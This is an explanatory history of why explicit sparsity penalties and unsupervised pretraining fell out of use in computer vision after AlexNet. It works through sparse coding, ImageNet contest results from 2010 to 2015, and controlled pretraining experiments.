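# Why explicit sparsity objectives declined after deep learning's supervised breakthroughs of 2012

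## Sparsity objectives and unsupervised pretraining before 2012

An explicit sparsity objective is a penalty or constraint meant to make most of a neural network's internal values zero or nearly zero for any one input. It can apply during training or when the trained network processes a new input. Computer vision researchers widely used such objectives before 2012. Many trained a network first on unlabeled images, often with a sparsity penalty, and then on labeled ones. In 2012 AlexNet, a network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that was trained only on labeled images, won the contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Within a few years the leading vision systems used neither the unlabeled stage nor the sparsity penalty.

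### Networks, labels and hidden activations

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The outputs of a whole layer are a = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function. *Sparse autoencoder* (Ng, 2011), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because the training data contain no correct values for them, and the output of one hidden unit for one input is called a hidden activation.

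In supervised learning, each training image comes with its correct label, and training changes the weights in small steps that bring the network's answers closer to the labels. Researchers usually measure success by the error rate on test images not used in training. For ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, they mostly quote the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses.

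Unsupervised learning uses images without labels. A common way to get a training signal from them is to make each image its own target, so that the network learns to pass the image through a hidden layer and reproduce it at the output. This approach was attractive because unlabeled images are easy to obtain, while a network trained on few labeled images is prone to overfitting, which means it fits the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new images.

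### Sparse coding

Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field proposed in 1996, represents an input as a weighted sum of a few learned patterns. The set of patterns is the dictionary, and the weights form the code. In the version that Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give in their review of the field, the code for an input x is the h that minimizes

‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

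Here x is the input, a list of 144 numbers for a patch of 12 by 12 pixels. Each column of W is one pattern from the dictionary, and h holds one weight per pattern. Wh is the reconstruction, and ‖x − Wh‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the input and the reconstruction. The L1 norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in h. The L1 penalty is this norm multiplied by λ, a positive number that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives more zeros in h and a worse reconstruction.

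A dictionary with a single pattern shows why the absolute value produces exact zeros. Let w be a pattern of length one and c the inner product of w and x, which measures how well the input matches the pattern. Apart from a constant, the objective is then h² − 2ch + λ|h|. It is smallest at h = c − λ/2 if c is above λ/2, at h = c + λ/2 if c is below −λ/2, and at exactly zero for every c in between. Including a weak match would increase the penalty more than it reduces the error, so its weight is zero. A penalty on h² would instead give h = c/(1 + λ), which shrinks every weight but doesn't set any to zero.

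When many patterns overlap, the minimization must solve for all the weights together. If one pattern accounts well for an edge in the patch, similar patterns can get a weight of zero even though they also match the edge. Learning the dictionary adds an outer loop that holds the codes fixed, adjusts W to lower the total reconstruction error over the training set, recomputes the codes, and repeats. The columns of W must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could double the patterns and halve the weights, which would reduce the penalty without making anything sparser. Even after training, every new input needs its own minimization.

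Sparse coding was also used outside neural networks. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning for Image Analysis*, describe its use on image descriptors, which are short numerical summaries of small regions of a picture. An older method assigned each descriptor to exactly one entry in a codebook, while sparse coding represented it as a combination of a few entries. A system of this kind won the 2009 PASCAL VOC object recognition challenge.

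### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder computes the hidden activations h = f(Wx + b) in a single feedforward pass, with no search, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. If the hidden layer is at least as large as the input, the network can succeed by copying, so training needs another restriction. *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, by Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, mentions low dimension and sparsity as examples of properties that a method can impose on the representation. A sparse autoencoder relies on sparsity, so its hidden layer can be larger than its input.

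The objective can look almost the same as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, gives a modern form that amounts to ‖x − D(h)‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where D is the decoder. Here h is the encoder's output instead of a list of numbers optimized separately for each image. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder, and after that, computing the code for a new image takes one matrix multiplication and one application of f. The encoder's code may be worse than the one a full minimization would find. A hybrid from 2008, predictive sparse decomposition, kept the minimization during training and added a third term, ‖h − f(x)‖², which pulled the optimized code and the encoder's prediction toward each other. After training, it used only the encoder.

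Before 2012 few papers on sparse autoencoders actually used the L1 penalty, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several put the penalty on average activity, as Ng does. In the lecture notes ρ̂ⱼ is the average activation of hidden unit j over the training set, ρ is a small target such as 0.05, and the training cost gains the term

β Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

where β sets how much the term counts. The bracket is zero when a unit's average hits the target and grows as the average moves away. With a target of 0.05 and natural logarithms, a unit that averages 0.1 adds about 0.017 and a unit that averages 0.5 adds about 0.49. This works differently from the L1 penalty, since it concerns each unit's average over many images and sets no direct limit on how many units respond to a particular one.

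Ng trained 100 hidden units this way on patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and they came to detect edges at different positions and angles. In the notes, Ng writes that the plain method could not compete with the best hand-designed features in vision, but that more elaborate versions often could.

### Training one layer at a time

All these methods yield one layer of features. Deep networks have several, and before 2006 researchers had little luck with them, convolutional networks aside (these apply the same small filters at every position in an image). Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, recall that deep networks mostly did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. They suspected that training from random starting weights got stuck in poor solutions. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for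 Deep Belief Nets*, had just found a way around the problem. The recipe that grew out of their work is unsupervised pretraining, and in its common form it went like this:

1. Train one hidden layer on unlabeled data.
2. Freeze its weights, run the data through it, and treat the resulting activations as a new data set.
3. Train the next layer on that data set in the same way, and continue until the network is deep enough.
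4. Add an output layer and train the whole network on labeled examples. This last stage is fine-tuning.

Hinton and colleagues reached 1.25% error on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier, stood at 1.4%, and the best ordinary networks without special tailoring to the task at 1.5%. (Their own fine-tuning used a different algorithm, which treated the network as a model of images and labels together.)

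Their method had no sparsity term. It was built from restricted Boltzmann machines, each with a layer of visible units connected only to a layer of hidden units. Training makes the real data more probable under the model, and a single pass through a sigmoid then gives the probability that each hidden unit switches on. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues got similar results when they replaced these machines with ordinary autoencoders. They also tested pretraining on a non-image task, forecasting the next month's return on a cotton futures contract. Pretraining lowered test error from 43.0% to 35.8% when they adapted the Boltzmann machine to continuous inputs, but with the original binary version the error was 45.0%.

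Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, used another restriction. They corrupted each input, for instance by setting randomly chosen pixels to zero, and trained the autoencoder to restore the clean original. Copying the corrupted input would not restore the original, so the hidden layer can be large without any penalty on its activity.

| Method | How it obtains the hidden values | Explicit sparsity objective |
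|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | A minimization for every input | Yes, an L1 penalty |
| Predictive sparse decomposition | A minimization in training, one pass afterwards | Yes, an L1 penalty |
| Sparse autoencoder | One pass | Yes, in several forms |
| Denoising autoencoder | One pass | No |
| Plain restricted Boltzmann machine | One pass | No |

Pretraining and sparsity were therefore separate choices, though some groups combined them. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, by Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, was an early success in 2006. They learned 50 sparse features from 5-by-5-pixel patches of MNIST digits and used them as the starting filters in the first layer of a convolutional network. That layer stayed fixed for the first ten passes through the labeled data, and then all the layers trained together. On 60,000 digits plus 550,000 distorted copies,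 the network had an error of 0.49% from random starting weights and 0.39% with the sparse pretraining, the lowest reported on MNIST at the time. Without the distorted copies, pretraining reduced the error from 0.70% to 0.60%, and with only 20,000 training digits, from 1.01% to 0.89%.

The gain is consistent but small. The drop in error from 0.49% to 0.39% amounts to ten of the 10,000 test digits. Ranzato and colleagues noted that their record was not statistically different from the 0.40% of an earlier convolutional network trained without pretraining. Their sparsity came from a constraint rather than a penalty, using an activation function that kept each unit inactive on most inputs. They did not run the same network with non-sparse pretraining, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from sparsity and how much from pretraining itself.

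### ReLU and dropout

Two techniques that entered wide use around 2012 put zeros into a network without a sparsity objective. The first is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the activation function max(0, x). A unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and exactly zero otherwise. A unit whose sum is negative for half of all images therefore outputs zero for that half, although no term in the objective rewards zeros. Zeros that arise this way, from the activation function and ordinary training, are natural sparsity. ReLU also makes deep networks easier to train. As the error signal travels backward from the output, it is multiplied at each layer by the slope of the activation function. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so five sigmoid layers cut the signal to less than a thousandth, ignoring the effect of the weights. The slope of a ReLU is 1 wherever the unit is active.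 Bengio and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that hidden units may specialize sooner when the signal flows along only a few paths.

Dropout sets a new random set of hidden units to zero at each training step. Because any unit may be missing, the network cannot rely on fragile combinations of particular units, which reduces overfitting. After training, all the units are used. Dropout chooses which units are zero at random, whereas in a sparse code the choice depends on the image and carries information about it. Bengio and colleagues class dropout as noise and compare it to the noise in a stack of denoising autoencoders. AlexNet used both ReLUs and dropout.

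### Three explanations and three declines

The sparsity term may have been dropped because it did not improve accuracy. If so, networks with and without it should score about the same in controlled comparisons, at least where labels are plentiful. Sparsity may also have required too much computation, which can be checked by counting operations. A third possibility is that sparsity's main benefit was interpretability, meaning hidden units whose role a person can recognize, and that few researchers were seeking this at the time. In that case, sparsity should return once interpretability becomes a goal. These explanations are compatible, and each may account for a different part of the decline.

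Unsupervised pretraining, iterative sparse coding and sparsity penalties went out of use at roughly the same time. When pretraining declined, any sparsity term that belonged to it went too, regardless of the term's merits. Computation is most plausible as an explanation for the decline of iterative sparse coding, which requires a separate minimization for every input. Researchers can add a sparsity penalty to almost any network, including one that learns only from labels. The penalty is one more term in the objective and needs no separate minimization for each input, so computation alone would hardly explain why people stopped using it.

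## The contest and benchmark record from 2010 to 2015

Only half of the entry that won the first ImageNet contest in 2010, two years before AlexNet, used sparse coding, and that half had already dropped the L1 penalty. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the whole entry as an average of six sparse-coding models. They report a top-1 error, the share of images for which the single best guess is wrong, of 47.1% and a top-5 error of 28.2%. The entry was not a neural network and used nothing like the layer-by-layer pretraining of that period.

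### The winning system of 2010

The organizers supplied 1.2 million labeled training images in 1,000 categories and tested the systems on 150,000 new ones. Berg, Li and Deng (2010), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, counted 35 submissions from 11 teams. The winners came from NEC Laboratories America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers University. Lin, Lv and colleagues, in *Large-scale Image Classification*, describe their method, which treated each image like this:

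1. Shrink the image to at most 500 pixels a side and cover it with a dense grid of square patches, 16, 24 or 32 pixels wide.
2. Summarize each patch with hand-designed descriptors. One kind, HOG, records the directions of edges, and another, LBP, records texture.
3. Code each descriptor in terms of a codebook, a fixed set of typical descriptors that a clustering algorithm has found without using labels.
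4. Pool the codes over regions of the image, for example by keeping the largest value in each region. The result is one vector of roughly 82,000 to 262,000 numbers.
5. Feed that vector to 1,000 linear classifiers, each trained to separate one category from all the others.

Only the last step used labels. The team ran the procedure with six pairings of descriptor and coding method, then combined the six sets of scores.

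Three of the six used local coordinate coding. For each descriptor, this method finds the 20 nearest entries in the codebook and computes the combination of them that best reconstructs the descriptor, with weights that add up to one. Every other entry gets a weight of zero, so with a codebook of 8,192 entries, more than 99.7% of the weights are zero. This constraint forces sparsity, although Lin and colleagues justified it by the closeness of the chosen entries rather than the number of zeros. The method has no L1 penalty, and a formula gives the best weights directly, without an iterative search. Lin and colleagues called it one way of doing sparse coding and found that it often classified images at least as well as traditional sparse coding.

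The other three used super-vector coding, which assigns each descriptor to its nearest codebook entry and records how the descriptor differs from that entry. These codes were not sparse once pooled over a whole image, so "six sparse-coding models" is a loose description. The largest set of codes took up 1.37 terabytes.

Computing time gave the team a practical reason to avoid the L1 version. In their contest slides, *ImageNet classification*, Lin, Lv and colleagues (2010) put the time for true sparse coding at about ten minutes for an ordinary image with 7,000 patches, compared with two seconds for their approximation. For 1.2 million images, that comes to about 23 years on one processor, compared with 28 days. So the most prominent success of sparse coding on ImageNet came from a team that had already stopped solving the minimization for each input.

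The winning system's codes were also not clearly better than the competition. In ImageNet's results table, a version of the system with only one kind of coding had a top-5 error of 34.6%. The runner-up, a team from Xerox Research Centre Europe that summarized descriptors in another way, had 33.6%. The winners had to combine several feature sets to reach 28.2%. The third-placed team had 44.6%, so both leading approaches were far ahead of the rest.

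### From Fisher vectors to AlexNet

The runner-up's approach, the Fisher vector, became the leading one in 2011. It starts from a statistical model of how descriptors are usually distributed, made up of a few hundred or a thousand overlapping clusters. For each cluster, it records how the descriptors of one image deviate from the model, much as super-vector coding does. As before, a linear classifier then classifies the image from these records. The method has no dictionary to fit by minimization and no term that encourages zeros.

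Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 data, because the organizers had released the labels of that test set. This makes it possible to compare the three approaches on the same images:

| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Six coding models, averaged (2010 winner) | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Two Fisher vector classifiers, averaged (2011) | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet | 37.5% | 17.0% |

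Fisher vectors cut the 2010 winner's top-5 error by 2.5 points, and AlexNet cut it by another 8.7. On a test set of 150,000 images, 8.7 points is about 13,000 images, too many to be due to chance. The gap was wider still on a larger version of ImageNet with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories, where a slightly deeper AlexNet had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best previously published result.

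The 2012 contest used a new test set. ImageNet (2012) published the scores with a short abstract from each team. AlexNet's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the next team's best had 26.2%. All five rival teams in the classification task built on Fisher vectors, and none of their abstracts mentions sparse coding. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, by the contest's organizers (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), lists the promising technique of each year: a close relative of local coordinate coding for 2010, Fisher vectors for 2011, and convolutional networks for 2012.

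Fisher vectors overtook sparse coding on ImageNet a year before deep learning arrived, so supervised deep networks can't be the whole reason sparse coding lost its lead there. The Fisher vector method used the same descriptors-plus-classifier design as sparse coding, but had no sparsity term.

### What AlexNet changed at once

AlexNet differed from the 2010 winner in nearly every part. It took raw pixels as input instead of hand-designed descriptors. It had 60 million weights in eight weighted layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. It used ReLUs and dropout, ran on graphics processors (GPUs), and enlarged its training data with altered copies of the images. It had no unsupervised stage or sparsity constraint.

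Both systems, however, had the same 1.2 million labeled images from the 2010 contest. The older design used the labels to train only the final classifiers, while AlexNet used them to train all its weights, including those of the first edge filters. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that most earlier labeled collections held only tens of thousands of images, and they thought ImageNet was large enough to train a big network "without severe overfitting".

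The two systems also took a similar amount of calendar time. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Lin and colleagues needed six hours to two days for each of their six feature sets on a cluster of 20 machines, then up to a week more to train the classifiers on 12 machines. AlexNet's advantage was therefore hardware that suited the operations of a convolutional network, and code that exploited it, rather than a longer run.

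For some of the components Krizhevsky and colleagues measured what happens without them. The table gives the resulting reductions in error, in percentage points.

| Component | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Twice as many filters, spread over two GPUs | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
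| Response normalization | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random changes of color and brightness in training | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling regions | 0.4 | 0.3 |

These are all small compared with the 8.7 points that separate AlexNet from Fisher vectors. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no error figures for the components that may have mattered most. They report only that the network overfitted substantially without random crops and mirror images, and also without dropout. For the ReLU, they report that a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, reached 25% training error six times faster than with tanh, an older S-shaped activation function. They add that they could not have experimented with networks of AlexNet's size using the older functions. If so, the ReLU made the other parts feasible, and removing it from the finished network would be a poor way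 to measure its contribution.

Response normalization is the closest thing in AlexNet to the competition between features in sparse coding. It divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squared activations of neighboring filters at the same position, so a strong activation in one filter shrinks those of its neighbors without setting them to zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare this to inhibition between neighboring neurons in the brain.

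AlexNet's training objective was the log-probability of the correct label, averaged over the training images. The only penalty was weight decay, which keeps the weights small and does not act on the activations. Krizhevsky and colleagues report no run with a sparsity penalty. Their experiments removed parts of AlexNet but never added parts of the older systems. The 8.7-point gap therefore doesn't show whether a sparsity penalty would have lowered the error a little further, made no difference, or raised it. The contest likewise compared complete systems that differed in perhaps ten ways at once, so its result is strong evidence that AlexNet as a whole worked better, but almost no evidence about the effect of any single component it lacked.

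### The pretraining that AlexNet left out, and the pretraining it used

Krizhevsky and colleagues left out unsupervised pretraining "to simplify our experiments", though they expected it to help, especially if computing power allowed much larger networks while the number of labeled images stayed the same. In the paper, they neither explained why they left out sparsity penalties nor predicted what effect the penalties would have.

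By its own account, the winning team had not tested unsupervised pretraining against training without it, and guessed that pretraining would help. This fits badly with a simple version of the accuracy explanation, in which the team compared the two approaches and dropped the one that scored worse. But after the network won by such a wide margin without pretraining, anyone who wanted to add an unsupervised stage had to show, through experiments with and without it, that it improved on a simpler recipe that already worked.

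The 15.3% entry did in fact use pretraining, only with labels. It averaged seven networks. Five of them trained on the contest data alone. The other two first learned to classify the whole of ImageNet as it stood in the fall of 2011, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then went through fine-tuning on the contest's 1,000 categories. The validation and test errors of these models were nearly identical, so Krizhevsky and colleagues use the two interchangeably:

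| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network, contest data only | 18.2% |
| One network, pretrained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| Five networks, contest data only | 16.4% |
| All seven networks | 15.3% |
| Best rival team (Fisher vectors) | 26.2% |

The pretrained network also had an extra convolutional layer, so the difference between 18.2% and 16.6% is not due to pretraining alone. AlexNet would have won the contest without pretraining, since the five networks trained without extra data were still almost ten points ahead of the best rival. The idea of learning first on a larger collection and fine-tuning afterwards survived in AlexNet, but the larger collection now had labels, so pretraining no longer needed sparsity to stop the network from copying its input.

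### The winners from 2013 to 2015

After 2012 the leading teams switched to convolutional networks almost immediately. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists the company Clarifai first, with entries between 11.2% and 12.5% top-5 error. Its single network had 12.5% error, compared with 18.2% for a single AlexNet on the previous year's data. Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, had published work on multi-layer sparse coding as recently as 2011. A team from the National University of Singapore followed at 13.0%, and one that entered as ZF had 13.5%. The Singapore team combined convolutional networks with an older approach, a refined version of the system that had won the 2012 PASCAL VOC contest.

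QData's (2016) slides on the contest's history list GoogLeNet (Google) and VGG (Oxford) as the leading entries of 2014, and MSRA (Microsoft) as the leading entry of 2015. The winning top-5 error was about 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. All three entries were deep convolutional networks trained on labels, with no penalty on their activations. The Oxford group made a typical switch, from Fisher vectors in 2012 to a network in 2014.

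Such a list covers only winners, so it doesn't show how many researchers went on using sparse coding for other purposes. A method can stay popular for a while after it stops winning contests. In June 2012, a year after Fisher vectors had overtaken sparse coding on ImageNet, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that the method "enjoys considerable popularity" as a way of learning features. This may be partly because many researchers worked on problems with far fewer labels than ImageNet.

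### Contests with few labels

Unsupervised features did much better in several contests of the same years that were designed to have few labels. The largest in 2011 was the Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge, organized by Guyon, Dror and colleagues and analyzed in their 2012 paper, *Analysis of the IJCNN 2011 UTL challenge*. Its 76 participants received large data sets from five fields (Arabic handwriting, video, small photographs, forest ecology and news text) and had to submit a new representation of the data instead of predictions. The organizers then trained a simple linear classifier on each representation, using 1 to 64 labeled examples, and scored it on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1.

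Participants had no labels in the first phase. In the second they had some, but for different categories from those in the final test. A deep learning team from Montreal won the second phase and had the top score on three of the five data sets. *Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge* (Mesnil, Dauphin and colleagues, 2012) describes the team's method, which built representations by stacking layers trained without labels, such as restricted Boltzmann machines and autoencoders. Participants used the second phase's labels only to choose among representations they had learned without labels, and nobody used them for training.

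Deep learning did not dominate, however. In the first phase the Montreal team came fourth. The winner used a sequence of transformations of a similarity measure, and the second-place team used the classical techniques of principal component analysis and k-means clustering. On the photographs in the second phase, the deep representation scored 0.503 and the clustering one 0.499. The margin was much larger on video, at 0.862 against 0.738. Guyon and colleagues conclude that unsupervised learning beat raw or simply rescaled data, and in the first phase it did so on four of the five data sets. That is good evidence that unlabeled data helps when labels are few, but it has little bearing on sparsity, since neither the Montreal team's methods nor k-means requires a sparsity term.

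Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012) won a smaller contest at that year's NIPS conference with a variant of sparse coding, described in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*. Entrants had 120 labeled examples of the ten categories in the test, and the winning method reached 48.6% accuracy, where guessing would give about 10%. The L1 penalty used in sparse coding sets some weights to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay active. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no reason to tie the two effects together, so they gave each hidden unit an on/off variable, called the spike, and a separate value, called the slab, that counts only when the spike is on. One parameter then controls how often a unit is active, and others control how large its value is.

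The resulting codes were very sparse. In an example with 6,000 hidden units and 100 image patches, the estimated probability that a unit was on fell below 1% in 99.7% of cases. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this strong restriction helps when labels are scarce because it leaves a classifier less room to overfit. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this suspicion. A simple feature extractor that only applies a threshold did best with all the labels, but ordinary sparse coding beat it when labels were few, and the spike-and-slab version did better still. The contest win carries less weight, since only four teams took part.

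Two contests at a 2013 workshop show the effect of the label supply more clearly, because the same organizers ran both (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013, *Challenges in Representation Learning*). One task was to recognize emotions in photographs of faces, using almost 36,000 labeled images. The top three teams all trained convolutional networks on the labeled images and altered copies of them, and reached accuracies of 71.2%, 69.3% and 68.8%. The first two had entered under the names "RBM" (for restricted Boltzmann machine) and "Unsupervised". The best team with hand-designed features reached 67.5%.

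The organizers also tested a convolutional network with fixed filters, training only the final classifier. The best single network had 60% accuracy, and a combination of several had 65.5%, higher than all but four of the 56 teams. Much of a convolutional network's performance on this task evidently came from its architecture. This is another reason to be cautious about crediting a winning network's score to how its features were learned, or to the absence of a sparsity penalty.

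The other task provided only 1,000 labeled examples, along with 130,000 unlabeled ones. The data were photographs of house numbers, which the organizers had scrambled so that the 218 teams would not recognize them. David Thaler won with 70.2% accuracy, using features from sparse filtering. This method trains features only to be sparse, not to reconstruct the input, so its objective is about as explicit as a sparsity objective can be. The result surprised Goodfellow and colleagues, since researchers had mostly regarded sparse filtering as a method that needed little computation and gave good but not the best results. They noted a recent trend in deep learning "to forego unsupervised learning entirely", which they thought probably arose because most data sets had enough labels.

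But Thaler and another successful competitor who used sparse filtering both found that features learned from the 1,000 labeled images alone worked better than features learned from the labeled and unlabeled images together. The organizers tentatively attribute this to the labeled images coming from a harder part of the collection than the unlabeled ones. The second-placed entry, by Dong-Hyun Lee, did benefit from the unlabeled images, using a method that pushes the classifier toward confident predictions and has no sparsity term. The best system therefore included a sparsity objective even though the extra unlabeled data did not help it. It is hard to say how much the sparsity objective contributed, because Thaler also selected among the features with a second algorithm and blended three models.

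## Experiments on whether unsupervised pretraining still helped

Contests compare whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Between 2010 and 2014, several groups measured that effect by training the same network twice on the same labels, once from random starting weights and once from pretrained ones. In the early experiments, pretraining usually lowered the error. In the later ones, it helped when labels were scarce, but made little difference or slightly worsened results when they were plentiful.

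### Why pretraining worked on handwritten digits

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues made the most thorough of the early comparisons in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). They trained sigmoid networks with one to five hidden layers, mostly on MNIST digits, and pretrained them with either restricted Boltzmann machines or denoising autoencoders. They tuned the layer size, learning rate and other settings separately for networks with and without pretraining, then trained the best versions from as many as 400 random starts. Earlier comparisons had used only a few random starts, so luck could have affected their results.

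With pretraining, test error fell steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from one to four, then rose at five. Without pretraining, test error rose after two layers and varied more between random starts as layers were added, and five-layer networks failed to train at all.

Erhan and colleagues considered two main explanations. The optimization explanation is that training from random weights gets stuck in poor solutions, while training from pretrained weights reaches better ones. The regularization explanation is that pretraining reduces overfitting by confining the network to solutions whose features reflect the structure of the images. These solutions tend to work better on new images even if they fit the training images no better.

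If pretraining helps optimization, it should lower the error on the training images, but if it acts as a regularizer, the training error should stay the same or rise while the test error falls. On MNIST the results mostly favored regularization. In networks with more than one hidden layer, pretraining did not generally improve the fit to the training images. But when Erhan and colleagues compared networks that fitted the training images equally well, the pretrained ones did better on the test images.

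Another experiment varied the size of the hidden layers from 25 to 800 units. Pretraining helped the large networks and hurt the small ones. A regularizer would have this effect, because a small network has little freedom to overfit and loses accuracy when it is restricted further. It is harder to see why a better starting point for optimization would make small networks worse.

One earlier result conflicted with this. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues had limited the top hidden layer to 20 units, so that it could not fit the training set by itself, and found that pretraining lowered the training error. But they had stopped training early, which can itself reduce overfitting. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without stopping early, the pretrained networks ended with a higher training error and a lower test error than those without pretraining.

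A simpler possibility was that pretraining just leaves the weights at a better size. To check this, Erhan and colleagues pretrained a network, recorded how large the weights in each layer had become, and drew new random weights from the same distribution. The new weights had the right sizes but were no longer adapted to one another. The average test errors on MNIST were:

| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
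|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random weights with the pretrained distribution | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pretrained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

With two hidden layers, the right sizes account for 0.08 points of a 0.40-point improvement, and with one they made things slightly worse. L1 and L2 penalties on the weights didn't come close to the benefit of pretraining either. (Like AlexNet's weight decay, these penalties are not explicit sparsity objectives.)

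### Pretraining as a prior

A regularizer normally adds a term to the training objective, and pretraining adds none. Erhan and colleagues explained how it could still act like one. Imagine dividing all possible settings of the weights into regions, so that training that starts in a region stays there and ends at that region's solution. Let πₖ be the probability that pretraining ends in region k, and vₖ the region's volume. Pretraining then amounts to a prior, a preference for some settings over others before the network has seen any labels. The corresponding penalty in region k is

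−log(πₖ/vₖ)

For example, suppose pretraining reaches one region half the time and another of equal volume once in a million times. The penalty in the second is higher by log(500,000), or about 13. The penalty is constant within each region, so it doesn't push the weights during fine-tuning and matters only through the choice of starting point. Erhan and colleagues meant this as an illustration, since they had no formula for these probabilities or volumes.

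Ordinary regularizers matter less as the training set grows, because a network has trouble overfitting a very large set. To test whether this held for pretraining, Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST, which generates practically endless digits by distorting the originals. Networks without pretraining trained on 10 million labeled digits, while the pretrained ones had 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million with labels. The pretrained networks still finished with lower error, whether they had one hidden layer or three. By contrast, the best strength for the L1 and L2 penalties was zero. In a one-layer comparison, pretraining also lowered the error on the training examples, which fits the optimization explanation.

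Erhan and colleagues attributed this to early training having an outsized influence. As the weights grow, the network becomes less able to move from one region of parameter space to another, so a poor start can still affect it millions of examples later. They tested this by replacing one million of the 10 million examples at a time. Replacing the earliest examples changed the trained network more than replacing any later ones except the very last.

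If this result held in general, plentiful labels would not have made pretraining redundant. But it came from distorted copies of a single set of digits, with one random initialization per network, and Erhan and colleagues warned that other data might lead to different conclusions. Their networks also all used sigmoid units, which soon went out of fashion.

### ReLU networks with and without pretraining

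Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with three activation functions, the ReLU, tanh and softplus. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth curve that resembles the ReLU but never reaches zero. They pretrained the networks as denoising autoencoders, setting each pixel to zero with a probability of 25%. Most networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units.

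The experiments used four image collections. For training, MNIST and CIFAR-10 each supplied 50,000 images, NORB supplied 233,172 photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, and NISTP supplied almost 82 million images of distorted handwritten characters in 62 categories. The table gives the test error without pretraining, then with it.

| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
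|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.43% → 1.20% | 50.86% → 49.96% | 32.64% → 32.86% | 16.40% → 16.46% |
| Tanh | 1.57% → 1.16% | 52.62% → 50.79% | 36.46% → 35.89% | 19.29% → 17.66% |
| Softplus | 1.77% → 1.17% | 53.20% → 49.52% | 35.48% → 33.27% | 17.68% → 19.19% |

Pretraining improved the tanh networks on all four datasets. Glorot and colleagues concluded that it brought almost no improvement with ReLUs. That conclusion is a little too strong for MNIST, where pretraining removed about a sixth of the ReLU network's errors. But on NISTP and NORB, the two largest datasets, the ReLU networks did very slightly better without pretraining.

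On those two collections, switching from tanh to ReLU also helped more than pretraining did. Pretraining reduced a tanh network's error on NORB from 19.29% to 17.66%, while a ReLU network reached 16.40% without it. A researcher with many labels could therefore get a better result by changing one line of code than by adding an unsupervised stage. The softplus result on NORB shows that pretraining could also increase error.

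Glorot and colleagues then pretrained networks on all the NORB training images and fine-tuned them on labeled subsets of increasing size. The tanh networks benefited from pretraining at every size. The ReLU networks benefited a lot when there were few labels, but less as the number of labels grew, and with all the labels they performed equally well with or without pretraining.

"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" reported that pretraining also helped outside vision when labels were scarce. One task was to predict a restaurant review's star rating, from one to five, using 10,000 labeled reviews and 300,000 unlabeled ones. A pretrained ReLU network with three hidden layers had a root-mean-square error of 0.746 stars. Without pretraining, the error never fell below 0.833.

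An earlier result by Nair and Hinton doesn't quite agree with the NORB figures. Pretraining their ReLU networks with restricted Boltzmann machines reduced the error on NORB from 17.6% to below 16%. Glorot and colleagues considered the two results compatible because the kind of pretraining was different. They also pointed out that their own network had an error of 16.4% without pretraining, much better than Nair and Hinton's 17.6%. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the baselines, since pretraining looks more useful when the network without it is weak.

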